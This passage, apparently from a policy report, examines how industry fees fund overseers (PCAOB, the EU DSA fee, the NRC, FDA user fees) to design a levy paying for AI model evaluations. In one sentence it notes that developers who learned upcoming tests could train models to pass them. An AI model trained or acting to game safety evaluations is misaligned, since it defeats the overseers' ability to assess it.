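The averages cover the months of the previous calendar year. In 2026 the total for companies and investment funds was $280.3 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*. If the payers' combined value were $70 trillion, a company worth $70 billion would make up 0.1% of it and owe $280,300. The board counts investment funds at a tenth of their value, so a fund of the same size would owe about $28,000. If every share price doubled, nobody's bill would change, because bills depend only on the payers' relative values.

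Companies worth $75 million or less and funds of $500 million or less pay nothing. The threshold gives companies little reason to stay small, because in this example a company worth $76 million would owe about $300. The board takes its figures from recognised market data providers, so a company cannot lower its bill by reporting a smaller number.

The fee also has thousands of payers, so even a very large company could leave without doing the budget much harm. Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit* reported that the board's early bills would go to more than 8,500 companies. Just under two-thirds owed $1,000 or less, and the thousand largest covered 87% of the total. An AI levy with six payers would lack this protection against a payer leaving, however good its formula.

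A company has 30 days to pay and 60 days to dispute its bill. After the due date it owes interest at 6% a year, which would be a minor penalty for a large company. The more serious penalty is that auditors generally may not sign a clean opinion on the accounts of a company with an overdue fee. Companies need that opinion to meet their duties to investors, so few would risk losing it over a small bill. Auditors may make a one-time exception for an urgent filing, and they may also sign while the board considers a dispute.

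An AI levy could copy this penalty by barring evaluators from approving a developer that is behind on its payments. The penalty would work only if the developer needed approval, for instance to sell to government. If evaluation remained voluntary, a developer could avoid an unwelcome examination by not paying.

#### Whether inspections improve audits

The best evidence comes from comparing auditors that the board can inspect with those it cannot. Some foreign governments refused to let its inspectors in, even though auditors in those countries had clients listed in the United States. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways, so this comparison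 is weaker evidence than Gujarat's random assignment.

Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett used a different comparison in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020). Because the board began inspecting auditors at different times, the researchers could separate its effect from general changes in the market. Share prices responded more strongly to unexpected profits after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the accounts more. Together these studies make a good case that inspections help, but neither shows whether the benefit justifies a particular budget.

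Inspections have not made audits reliable in general. Inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

#### The leak to KPMG

Inspections lose much of their value if an audit firm knows which files the inspectors will open. In 2015 KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, was doing badly in its inspections by the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and hired Brian Sweet from the board's staff. Sweet brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Over the next two years, other board employees, including one who hoped for a job at KPMG, supplied more. KPMG staff used the information to review the audit files again before the inspectors arrived.

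In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the leak and over cheating on internal training exams. Under the levy, KPMG had no say over the board's income, but it could still offer jobs to the board's staff. AI evaluators would have a similar weakness if developers learned which tests were coming, because a developer could train a model to pass them.

#### The SEC's power over the budget

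The SEC, rather than any company, controls the board's budget. The SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes a process that took ten months. The board sent an outline in March 2025, received guidance and submitted a preliminary budget. The SEC replied with a "passback" letter in November, and the board adopted a final budget on 19 December. The SEC approved it on 22 January 2026, after the budget year had begun.

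The SEC approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), down 9.4% from $399.7 million in 2025 (Bramwell, 2024, *SEC OKs PCAOB Budget for 2025*). The fee that companies pay to fund the board fell further, by 18.4% to $306 million. CFO Dive reported that the SEC also cut the chair's pay by 52% and that of other board members by 42%. Although the board's money comes from companies, the White House budget office determined that it must hold back $20.6 million of its 2026 budget under a law meant to restrain government spending.

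King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026) reports that Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, called this oversight a "crucial check" on the board's authority and compared the fee to a tax. This is a reasonable argument for having somebody approve the budget, since companies cannot refuse to pay. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* reports that Kara Stein, then a board member, pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act allows salaries comparable to those in the private sector, which she considered essential for overseeing a complex profession. A pay cut of this kind would be even harder on an AI evaluator competing with frontier developers for staff.

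The budget cuts followed an attempt to close the board. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have moved its duties to the SEC and ended its separate fee. The Senate's parliamentarian advised in June that this part broke the rules for budget bills, and the Senate dropped it. In July the board's chair, Erica Williams, left at Atkins's request. The SEC can remove board members at will because a 2010 Supreme Court decision struck down their protection from dismissal.

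The SEC has since appointed a new chair and three new members. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that the chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired auditor from EY, another of the four largest firms, and that new administrations often replace board members. In June 2026 the board proposed to withdraw some of its 2024 rules on quality control. According to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*, one of them required the largest audit firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls. In August the board was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

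These changes favour audit firms, but that alone does not prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. They do show that a secure source of income does little to protect an overseer whose leaders and budget depend on another body. Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, reports that the board has adopted a 2027 budget of $350 million, about 12% less than in 2025, and that the SEC must still approve it.

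### The EU's supervisory fee

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes very large platforms and search engines pay for their supervision, in addition to the audits they buy themselves. The European Commission estimates what supervision will cost in the coming year and divides that amount among the services. The Commission's regulation on the fee, which Eurlexa reproduces, adjusts each service's share for its average monthly users in the EU and the number of days it has been under the Commission's supervision.

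No company has to pay more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income from the previous financial year. If a company's share exceeds its cap, the other companies split the excess, up to their own caps. Suppose supervision costs €60 million and the Commission supervises three services from different companies, with 100 million, 100 million and 200 million users.

1. By users alone, the companies owe €15 million, €15 million and €30 million.
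2. The third company made a profit of €20 billion, so its cap is €10 million. The other two share the remaining €20 million and now owe €25 million each.
3. If the second company made a loss, its cap is zero. The first would have to pay €50 million, but its own cap allows that only if it made at least €100 billion. With a smaller profit, the fees no longer cover the full cost.

A fee cap based on profit protects struggling companies, but it also exempts companies that lose money because they are spending heavily to grow. When Meta challenged the fee in 2024, it complained that loss-making companies paid nothing however many users they had. In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. ChatGPT had a reported 159 million monthly users in the EU, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. Designation makes a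 service liable for the fee, but under the profit-based cap OpenAI would owe nothing for any year that followed a loss.

#### The Meta and TikTok judgments

The law did not specify how to count users. Companies used different methods for their own figures, and some kept theirs confidential, so in 2023 the Commission estimated users with data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. It attached its method to the individual decisions setting each company's fee. Meta and TikTok sued, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions on their 2023 fees.

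The companies won on procedure in the General Court of the European Union's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025). The judges accepted that the Commission could use one method for everyone and rely on outside data. But counting users was an essential part of calculating the fee, and the Act required the Commission to put the detailed calculation in a delegated act. A delegated act is a general rule that the Commission makes under powers in the law, after consulting experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can object before it takes effect. The Commission had avoided that scrutiny by attaching the method to individual decisions.

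The Commission argued that it might have to update a detailed method every year. The judges replied that the Commission had not shown why this method was too detailed for a delegated act. They still kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after the judgment becomes final, because immediate refunds could have left the Commission without money for supervision and they had found nothing wrong with the obligation to pay.

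The Commission appealed on 20 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission filed appeal against General Court judgment*. Other companies joined the dispute, and by March 2026 eleven cases were pending over fees set in 2023, 2024 and 2025. Six concerned the latest fees and were brought by companies including Google, Amazon and Zalando. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reported that the new complaints covered the use of group-wide profits as well as the counting of users. In August, Brandstätter's *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (2026) found the method still unsettled.

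The fees are small for companies this large. Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). A low rate evidently does not prevent lawsuits, perhaps because a company that successfully challenges the fee formula saves money every year and weakens its regulator's position.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) states that every company paid its 2025 bill on time, for a total of €54.8 million. The Commission had expected to spend €58.2 million on supervision that year but spent only €42.6 million, partly because new staff arrived later than planned. It will count the surplus of €15.7 million towards its costs for 2027. An AI fund could easily overestimate its spending in the same way, since qualified evaluators are scarce.

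An AI levy would be safer from this kind of challenge if the law specified the base, the data source, the cap and how to treat loss-making companies. The annual budget and each company's figures could then change without new legislation. Computing power would be a risky base to fix in law, because developers and regulators may disagree about how to measure it and the right measure may change as chips do. The law should also require companies to pay while they dispute a bill, so that evaluators' funding does not depend on a court keeping the fees in force.

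### Nuclear fees and political direction

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear reactors. A law enacted in January 2019 requires it to recover nearly all of its budget from the industry, apart from some activities that Congress excludes. Companies pay by the hour when the NRC reviews an application, and they pay the same annual fee of about $5 million for each operating power reactor.

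Politicians still influence the NRC even though the industry funds it. Congress decides each year how much the NRC may spend, and the fees repay the Treasury. Congress can also change the fees to promote a policy. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 cut the hourly rate for companies developing advanced reactors, which since October 2025 have paid less than half the ordinary rate. The Act also required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit civilian nuclear power.

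In May 2025 President Trump went further with an executive order requiring the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to enforce the deadline by capping the hourly fees it could recover. The order also required the NRC to reconsider the scientific model behind its radiation limits. The following month Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners.

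Supporters of the deadline are right that a regulator that charges by the hour loses nothing when a review drags on, while the applicant pays for the delay. But once fees are capped, a difficult safety question can cost the regulator money. An AI fund could avoid both problems by paying evaluators a fixed price for a planned set of tests and keeping a separate reserve for unexpected findings.

The NRC and the PCAOB both had dependable income and clear legal authority to collect it, but elected politicians or their appointees changed each body's budget, fees or leadership within about two years. Some of this is legitimate, because voters should be able to change how a public body works. It becomes a problem for safety evaluation if the government also wants the industry to grow quickly and can cut the evaluators' budget when they slow that growth.

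Kalkar and colleagues propose that a publicly accountable body approve an AI fund's budget and fees, and cite the SEC's role as a model. The PCAOB's experience suggests limiting that power. Lawmakers could approve budgets for several years at a time, and let the previous budget continue, adjusted for inflation, if the approving body fails to act. They could also bar the approving body from changing individual evaluators' pay or removing particular tests. Congress could still repeal any of these protections, but it would have to do so openly. Congress set a similar constraint on drug fees, which the Food and Drug Administration may collect only if Congress also provides a minimum amount of public money.

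### A $200 million levy on six developers

Suppose Congress decided to spend $200 million a year on AI evaluation, a little over half the PCAOB's 2026 budget, and charged the six companies that signed the White House accord. It could split the cost in proportion to revenue, or charge every developer the same amount, as the NRC does with reactors. The table uses rounded revenue for each company's last full financial year, ending in December 2025 or January 2026. It also shows the revenue-based charge with each company's share capped at 25% of the total.

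| Developer | Revenue | Charge by revenue | By revenue, with 25% cap | Equal charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | $403 billion | $94.0 million | $50.0 million | $33.3 million |
| Nvidia | $216 billion | $50.4 million | $50.0 million | $33.3 million |
| Meta | $201 billion | $46.9 million | $50.0 million | $33.3 million |
| SpaceX (including xAI) | $19 billion | $4.4 million | $25.7 million | $33.3 million |
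| OpenAI | $13 billion | $3.0 million | $17.6 million | $33.3 million |
| Anthropic | $5 billion | $1.2 million | $6.8 million | $33.3 million |
| **Largest payer's share** | | 47% | 25% | 17% |
| **Gap if the largest payer leaves** | | $94.0 million | $50.0 million | $33.3 million |

The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from press reports and are less certain than the others, but they have little effect on the result. If the revenues of the three smallest payers were twice as large, Alphabet's share would still be 45%.

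If companies pay in proportion to revenue, the burden is small, since the whole levy is about 0.02% of their combined revenue. However, OpenAI and Anthropic together pay only about 2% of the levy, although evaluators would spend much of their time on these two companies' models. Both have grown very quickly, so the previous year's accounts also understate their present size. If every company pays the same amount instead, the charge is about 0.7% of Anthropic's revenue and less than 0.01% of Alphabet's. An equal charge would burden new developers most, and established companies might support it for that reason.

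The cap falls between the two, but it also shifts the burden, which its supporters may not expect. Alphabet saves $44 million, and SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic pay most of that instead, because Nvidia and Meta soon reach the cap too. Anthropic then pays about eleven times as large a share of its revenue as Alphabet does.

The definition of a frontier developer could matter more than any of these choices. Nvidia builds AI models but earns most of its money from chips, so it might argue that the levy should not apply to it. If it succeeded, Alphabet's share of an uncapped revenue charge would rise to 63%, or about $126 million.

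If Alphabet left instead and the budget stayed at $200 million, the other five companies' bills would rise by 89% under the revenue charge. Nvidia's bill would rise from $50.4 million to about $95 million, which would give it a strong reason to challenge the levy too. Under an equal charge, the bills would rise by 20%, to $40 million each.

A lawsuit could do as much damage as a departure if companies may withhold money they dispute. Meta's first challenge to the EU fee took 19 months to reach a judgment. During a case that long, Alphabet could withhold two annual payments under the revenue charge, worth $188 million, or almost enough to fund a full year of evaluation. If the law made Alphabet pay before the case was decided, the evaluators could keep working, but the fund might later have to refund part of the money. It would need a reserve to repay it without cancelling tests.

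## Drug user fees and review deadlines

Companies that cannot refuse to pay a fee may still bargain over what they get in return. American drug companies have done so since 1992, when Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge them for reviewing new medicines. The FDA decides whether a drug may be sold in the United States, and in return for the fees it accepted target dates for its decisions. This is one of the most closely studied cases of an industry paying its examiner, and researchers have found better evidence of harm from the target dates than from the fees.

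### The bargain of 1992

Before the fees, reviews were slow and the FDA had too few people to speed them up. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), a submission from a business lobby that supports the fees, puts the average review in 1992 at more than 29 months. Companies lost sales while they waited, and patients went without treatments that were already available abroad. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) tried to solve both problems, and it still works in much the same way:

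1. Congress sets the total fee revenue for the first year and a formula for adjusting it in later years.
2. Companies pay when they submit an application, and then every year for each product they have on the market.
3. The FDA commits to performance goals, mostly deadlines. These goals are in a letter to Congress and not in the Act itself.
4. The FDA spends the fees on drug review, mainly on staff. Under the first agreement it hired nearly 600 reviewers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*.
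5. The authority to collect fees expires after five years unless Congress renews it.

The FDA's main goal today is to decide 90% of applications for drugs with new active ingredients on time. It has ten months for a standard review and six for a priority review, which it gives to drugs that could be a significant improvement on existing treatments. These periods start after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so the totals are about twelve and eight months. The FDA can meet its goal either by approving the drug or by sending a "complete response letter", which turns the application down in its present form and lists what is wrong with it.

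According to the Chamber, the median approval now takes twelve months for standard drugs and eight for priority drugs. These figures match the deadlines, which suggests that the deadlines strongly influence when the FDA decides.

#### What companies pay

The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists the fees for the budget year that began in October 2026. The application fee is $4,600,753 if clinical data are required and half that if they are not. The annual fee is $416,857 per product, with at most five such fees per approved application. A small business pays nothing for its first application, and drugs for rare diseases are usually exempt from the application fee.

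The FDA sets its fees to reach the total it is allowed to raise. The FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025* gives a target of $1.479 billion for that year, with 20% to come from application fees and 80% from annual product fees. The FDA collected the equivalent of 68 full application fees at about $4.3 million each, and annual fees on 2,781 products at about $404,000 each.

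Splitting the fee this way steadies the FDA's income. In 2024, application fees fell 25% short of the forecast because the agency received fewer fee-paying applications than expected, but annual fees came in 6% above forecast, and the total was almost exactly as forecast. An AI fund that charged only for each model tested would have no annual fees to offset the shortfall in a year with few releases.

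The FDA pools the money and does not treat it as payment for any particular review, so the annual part resembles a levy more than a user fee. The FDA also earns nothing extra by approving a drug. The application fee is due on submission, whatever the outcome. Once a drug is approved, its maker owes the annual fee, but because the formula fixes the total, adding a product mainly lowers the fees on the others.

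A company can resubmit a rejected application without paying again, so a rejection can leave the FDA with more work for the same money. This gives the agency a weak incentive to approve the first time, though individual reviewers may never notice it. A fund that pays for AI evaluations could avoid this incentive by budgeting for repeat tests.

Companies have little choice about paying. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority to assess and use drug fees*, the FDA may not accept an application until the company has paid all the fees it owes, and the company cannot sell the drug without approval.

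### The minimum public contribution

When the programme began, fees paid for 7% of the cost of drug review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024). In 2025 they paid for 77%, or $1.36 billion of $1.76 billion. Congress had meant the fees to supplement public money, not replace it, so it allowed the FDA to collect them only if public funding continued.

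The FDA has to meet three conditions each year. First, the annual spending law must state how much the agency may collect in fees. The other two conditions set minimum amounts of public money, based on 1997 levels and adjusted for inflation.

| What the law measures | Minimum for 2025 | Actual amount in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Public money Congress gives the FDA for salaries and expenses | $1.59 billion | $3.52 billion |
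| Public money the FDA spends on drug review | $287.6 million | $399.0 million |

If Congress provides less than the first minimum, the FDA must refund the fees. The FDA may fall up to 3% short of the second minimum without penalty, and up to 5% short if it lowers a later year's fees to compensate. If it falls further short, it cannot use the fees. A legislator who cut the FDA's public funding to save money would therefore risk losing the industry's much larger contribution as well.

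The rule has kept public money in the programme for three decades, but the public share has still shrunk because the minimums rise with inflation, while drug review has grown much faster. If the FDA had spent only the required minimum of public money in 2025, industry fees could have paid for the other 84% of drug review. A minimum set as a percentage of the budget would have prevented this.

In the latest renewal talks, the rule also gave companies a financial reason to oppose making the FDA more dependent on them. In November 2025 the FDA asked to widen the 3% to 5% margin to 15%, which would have let its public spending fall to about $244 million. It argued that budgets were uncertain and that missing the minimum would be "catastrophic" (minutes, FDA, 2025). Company representatives objected that Congress might then cut its contribution, and in December they added that the industry could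 end up paying an even larger share (further minutes, FDA, 2025).

The FDA's worry was reasonable too, because under an all-or-nothing condition a modest cut in public funding can shut down the whole programme. An AI fund could instead reduce the levy in proportion to any shortfall in public money. Congress would still lose some levy revenue by cutting its share, but the evaluators would not lose all their income at once.

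### Renewal every five years

The current Act expires on 30 September 2027. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates new goals and fee terms with the industry and sends the result to Congress. The Congressional Research Service notes that many consider the renewal "must pass" legislation, and that Congress has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged. The companies therefore help decide how much the FDA has to spend and how others judge its performance, and they do so just before its fee funding runs out. They do not pick their reviewers or decide what the FDA publishes.

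According to AgencyIQ's *Understanding the nuts and bolts of the reauthorization process for PDUFA VIII*, the industry's participants are staff from its two main trade associations, PhRMA and BIO, and from individual companies, while the FDA sends senior officials from the centres that review drugs. Patients, doctors and consumer groups have separate meetings. A log in the FDA's *PDUFA VIII* lists 57 sessions with industry between November 2025 and early January 2026, and three with everyone else.

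*BIO 2026* (Orelli, 2026) reported that the industry talks eventually ran to 127 sessions. By the sixth meeting with other groups, in April 2026, the FDA was presenting an agreement it had already proposed. FDA notes (2026) record that consumer advocates raised concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and independent researchers' access to data. Critics have much less influence over a deal if they first discuss it after the main parties have settled it.

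#### What the industry asked for

The companies first asked for a cheaper programme. According to the FDA (2025) minutes of the first finance meeting, they wanted to limit new staff, cap the adjustment for inflation, end the adjustment for growing workload and reduce the reserve. The FDA refused to discuss capping inflation at 1.5% or ending the workload adjustment.

These requests are not in themselves evidence of capture. The FDA ended 2025 with $414 million in unspent fees, and companies had reason to ask how it was using their money. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that companies questioned why payroll spending had risen in a year of staff cuts. The FDA later agreed in principle to report its payroll in more detail and offered the industry one technical meeting on finances a year, with published minutes. Companies that pay fees can reasonably expect this kind of reporting, and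 an AI fund could provide it without letting developers negotiate its budget.

The FDA published the proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032 in August 2026. Hobbs (2026), in *Watchdog Wednesday*, described it as the first in thirty years to be shorter and cheaper than its predecessor and to include less hiring. The review deadlines stay the same, according to Eglovitch, and the FDA will set aside money to restore staffing to its 2025 level. Both trade associations support the deal.

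The government also used the talks to encourage drug testing in the United States. It had wanted to charge companies an extra $10 million if they first tested a drug in humans overseas. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reported that this had become a $2 million discount for testing in the United States. Under the published proposal, a company pays half the application fee if it includes data from at least one early trial begun in the United States after October 2027. The discount is unrelated to the cost of reviewing a drug. Like the cheaper rates for advanced nuclear reactors, it shows that governments tend to use industry fees to pursue other policy goals.

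The agreement also provides for an outside assessment of how the FDA handles first reviews. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), the assessment is meant to reduce avoidable rejections, missed deadlines and extensions. These aims are worthwhile, but they mostly concern problems for companies. The public would learn more if the assessment also compared safety problems after late and early approvals.

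#### The state of the 2027 renewal

Public comments closed in October 2026, and the FDA must send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*. The fee changes require legislation. A dispute seemed possible in 2025, when Citeline's *Debate On FDA User Fee Reauthorization Begins To Take Shape* reported that the FDA's deputy commissioner, Grace Graham, had called for reforming the fees to ensure public trust, while a Democratic congressman defended them as effective. Democrats then won control of Congress in November 2026, which Hobbs expects to bring more oversight hearings. RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup* reports that a senior FDA official nonetheless thinks the election is unlikely to affect the renewal.

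The fees' expiry gives Congress a regular chance to correct mistakes, but it also gives the industry leverage over an agency that could lose most of its review budget. This leverage is limited because a lapse would slow reviews and delay drug companies' own products, so they lobby hard for renewal. AI developers might be content to see a levy lapse, because they could still release models. An AI levy with a fixed expiry date would therefore give its payers much more leverage than drug companies have. A permanent levy with a public review every five years would be safer.

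### Faster approvals and drug safety

Reviews became much faster after 1992. It is hard to establish whether they also became less careful, because many other things changed in the same years. Companies submitted different kinds of drugs, the FDA created a faster route for treatments for serious diseases such as AIDS, and doctors began to report more side effects.

Ernst Berndt, Adrian Gottschalk, Tomas Philipson and Matthew Strobeck compared new drugs from before and after the Act in *Industry funding of the FDA* (2005). After the Act, approval times fell further than they would have on the earlier downward trend. The share of drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons did not differ significantly between the two periods.

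This is only partly reassuring, because withdrawals are rare. *How safe are new drugs?*, a study of Canadian withdrawals, cites an American rate of 16 in 548 new drugs, or 2.9%. At that rate, about seven of every 250 drugs would be withdrawn. If a less careful FDA had raised that number to eleven, an increase of about half, a researcher still could not have ruled out chance.

A steady withdrawal rate can also hide a change in standards. In Canada, the share of drugs later withdrawn stayed the same for each five-year approval period from 1990 to 2009. But between 1998 and 2011, reports of side effects rose by 799% while prescriptions rose by only 107%. If regulators had become better at spotting dangerous drugs after approval, withdrawals should have gone up. According to the study, reviews before approval may have become less strict, but only internal documents could show whether they did.

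Boxed warnings, the most serious kind on an American drug label, are more common than withdrawals, so they are a more sensitive measure. Cassie Frank and colleagues counted both in *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval Has Also Seen Increased Black-Box Warnings and Market Withdrawals* (2014). Drugs approved after the Act had 26.7 new boxed warnings or withdrawals per 100 drugs within 16 years of approval, compared with 21.2 per 100 for drugs approved before it. Weaker reviews could explain the increase, but so could better detection of side effects or more potent drugs.

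#### Weighing speed against harm

Some additional harm might be worth accepting if faster reviews save enough lives. Philipson, Berndt, Gottschalk and Sun tried to weigh the harms against the benefits in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008). They estimated how much earlier drugs reached patients because of the Act, and what those extra months of sales were worth to companies and patients. The total was $14 billion to $31 billion, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life saved.

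To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs that companies submitted under the Act and later withdrew for safety reasons. They estimated that at most 56,000 years of life were lost, which they considered an extreme upper bound. Even this figure is 40% of their lowest estimate of the benefit.

The result is a serious argument for paying to speed up reviews, but it assumes that all the harm came from drugs that were later withdrawn. Drugs that stayed on sale with a new warning may also have injured people before the warning appeared, and the estimate omits those injuries. The benefits also come from patients getting useful medicines sooner, and earlier access to an AI model may not be worth as much.

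In *The risk we bear* (2008), Mary Olson studied individual drugs instead of whole periods. She compared how long the FDA took to review each drug with the number of serious reactions, including hospitalisations and deaths, that patients and doctors later reported. After adjusting for differences between drugs, she found that those with shorter reviews had more reports of serious harm. This is more direct evidence than a comparison of withdrawal rates. However, the FDA tends to speed up reviews of drugs for very ill patients, who are more likely to be hospitalised or die anyway, and statistical adjustments may not fully account for this.

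### Approvals just before the deadline

A deadline allows a sharper comparison, because drugs approved a week before it and some weeks after it went through the same system in the same period. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn made this comparison in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008). They found that once the Act set deadlines, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them.

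They then compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. An odds ratio is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in another.

| Later problem | Odds ratio for approvals just before a deadline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New boxed warning | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker discontinues a form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

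If 1% of drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 5% of those approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. Because the events are rare, the confidence intervals are very wide, and the true effect could be small or very large.

FDA staff challenged the study in the same journal later that year. They found errors in the data on approvals and deadlines, and reported that the relationship was no longer statistically significant when they repeated the analysis with the agency's own records. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data and replied that their main conclusion still held. The exchange left the size of the effect in doubt, because there were so few withdrawals that moving a handful of drugs from one group to the other can change the result.

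*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), by Carpenter, Jacqueline Chattopadhyay, Susan Moffitt and Clayton Nall, used a fuller dataset and several measures of safety. It again found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that these problems arose because deadlines cut short the discussion late in a review, when the most difficult questions remain.

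Nicholas Downing and colleagues later found a similar pattern in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017). Of the 222 drugs they followed, all approved from 2001 to 2010, 32% had a later safety problem that led to action. The rate of such problems was 1.9 times as high for drugs approved close to their deadline, and less than half as high for drugs reviewed in under 200 days. This last result conflicts with the idea that fast reviews are dangerous in themselves. The FDA may finish early when the evidence is clear and take until close to the deadline when it is not.

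The best objection to all these studies is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so they may reach the deadline more often and cause more trouble later, even if nobody rushes. But if difficulty were the whole explanation, drugs approved after the deadline should do at least as badly, since they took even longer. Carpenter and his colleagues included such drugs in their comparison group and still found more problems with drugs approved just before the deadline. Difficulty probably explains part of the pattern, and pressure to finish explains some of the rest.

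Any effect of more recent changes will take years to appear. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a 2026 review of drug development, cites evidence that only half of new boxed warnings appeared within seven years of a drug's introduction. In 2025 the FDA began a pilot scheme with much tighter deadlines, which aims to decide on selected drugs in one or two months. Reliable evidence on safety may not arrive until the 2030s.

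### Money, deadlines or staff

The Act made the FDA depend on the industry's money, required it to meet deadlines, and allowed it to hire many more reviewers. These changes came at the same time, and each could explain what followed.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on the money | More lenient decisions throughout the year as the fee share grows | No study isolates this effect |
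| Pressure from deadlines | Approvals bunched before deadlines, with more problems among them | Bunching is clear, and several studies link it to later problems |
| More staff | Faster reviews wherever the money comes from, without less care | Staff numbers explain much of the gain in speed |

Comparisons of drugs from before and after 1992, such as Berndt's or Frank's, cannot separate the effects of fees, staffing and deadlines, because all three changed at the same time. Comparing drugs within the same year isolates the effect of deadlines much better, because the FDA depends on fees just as much in the week before a deadline as in the week after it and has nearly the same staff. Fees and staffing alone therefore cannot explain a difference between the two weeks.

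Deadlines can also have this effect when no fee is involved. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals in several countries surged in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays, although no rule required a decision by then. Drugs approved in these surges later had more reports of serious harm. Regulators seem to try to finish pending reviews before a break, and a publicly funded evaluator could easily do the same.

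The most useful evidence on staffing comes from *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), in which Carpenter, Michael Chernew, Dean Smith and Mark Fendrick found that approval times fell as FDA staff numbers rose, and that it made little difference who paid for the reviewers. Congress could probably have achieved much of the improvement in speed with tax money, if it had been willing to spend it.

Higher fee income does not automatically lead to more staff, however. In 2025 the FDA's fee income rose, but its main drug centre had filled only one of the four reviewer posts funded by an adjustment for extra workload. The FDA's total staff time on drug review still grew by 3%, to the equivalent of 5,153 full-time employees, while the main drug centre's share fell slightly. If staff numbers fall further while fees and deadlines stay the same, researchers could learn more about the effect of staffing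 alone.

No one knows how dependence on industry money affects the FDA. The share of funding from fees rose gradually while medicine, drug companies and safety reporting were also changing, and there is no comparable FDA without fees to measure against. The Congressional Research Service reports that critics worry reliance on fees could affect scientists' impartiality. This is plausible, particularly because companies can reward or punish the agency as a whole during the renewal talks. No one has shown or ruled out that reliance on fees changes decisions on individual drugs.

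### The European and British agencies

Other regulators depend on fees even more heavily. *From FDA to MHRA* (2022), a BMJ investigation by Maryanne Demasi, reported that industry fees supplied 89% of the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) budget and 86% of the budget of Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), compared with 65% for American drug regulation.

The EMA coordinates reviews for the European Union, and national agencies do much of the scientific work and receive part of the fee. The EMA has up to 210 days to assess an application, but it stops the clock while the company answers questions, so a slow response does not reduce the reviewers' time. The FDA has less flexibility, although it can extend a deadline by three months when a company submits a major amendment. The agreement for 2028 would also allow one three-month extension after a meeting about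 problems at a factory.

A different risk is that an unrelated political decision can leave an examiner short of experts if its income depends on how much work it attracts. Before Brexit, Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, earned part of its income by assessing drugs for the European Medicines Agency. It lost that work after Brexit and planned deep staff cuts, even though it now had to make more decisions by itself.

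These agencies differ too much from the FDA for a comparison to test whether fees cause leniency, since national differences in law, medical practice and drug pricing could easily hide an effect. The agencies do show that heavy reliance on fees is common among medicines regulators, and that an agency can be funded by fees without having review deadlines that count against it.

### Release dates as deadlines for AI evaluators

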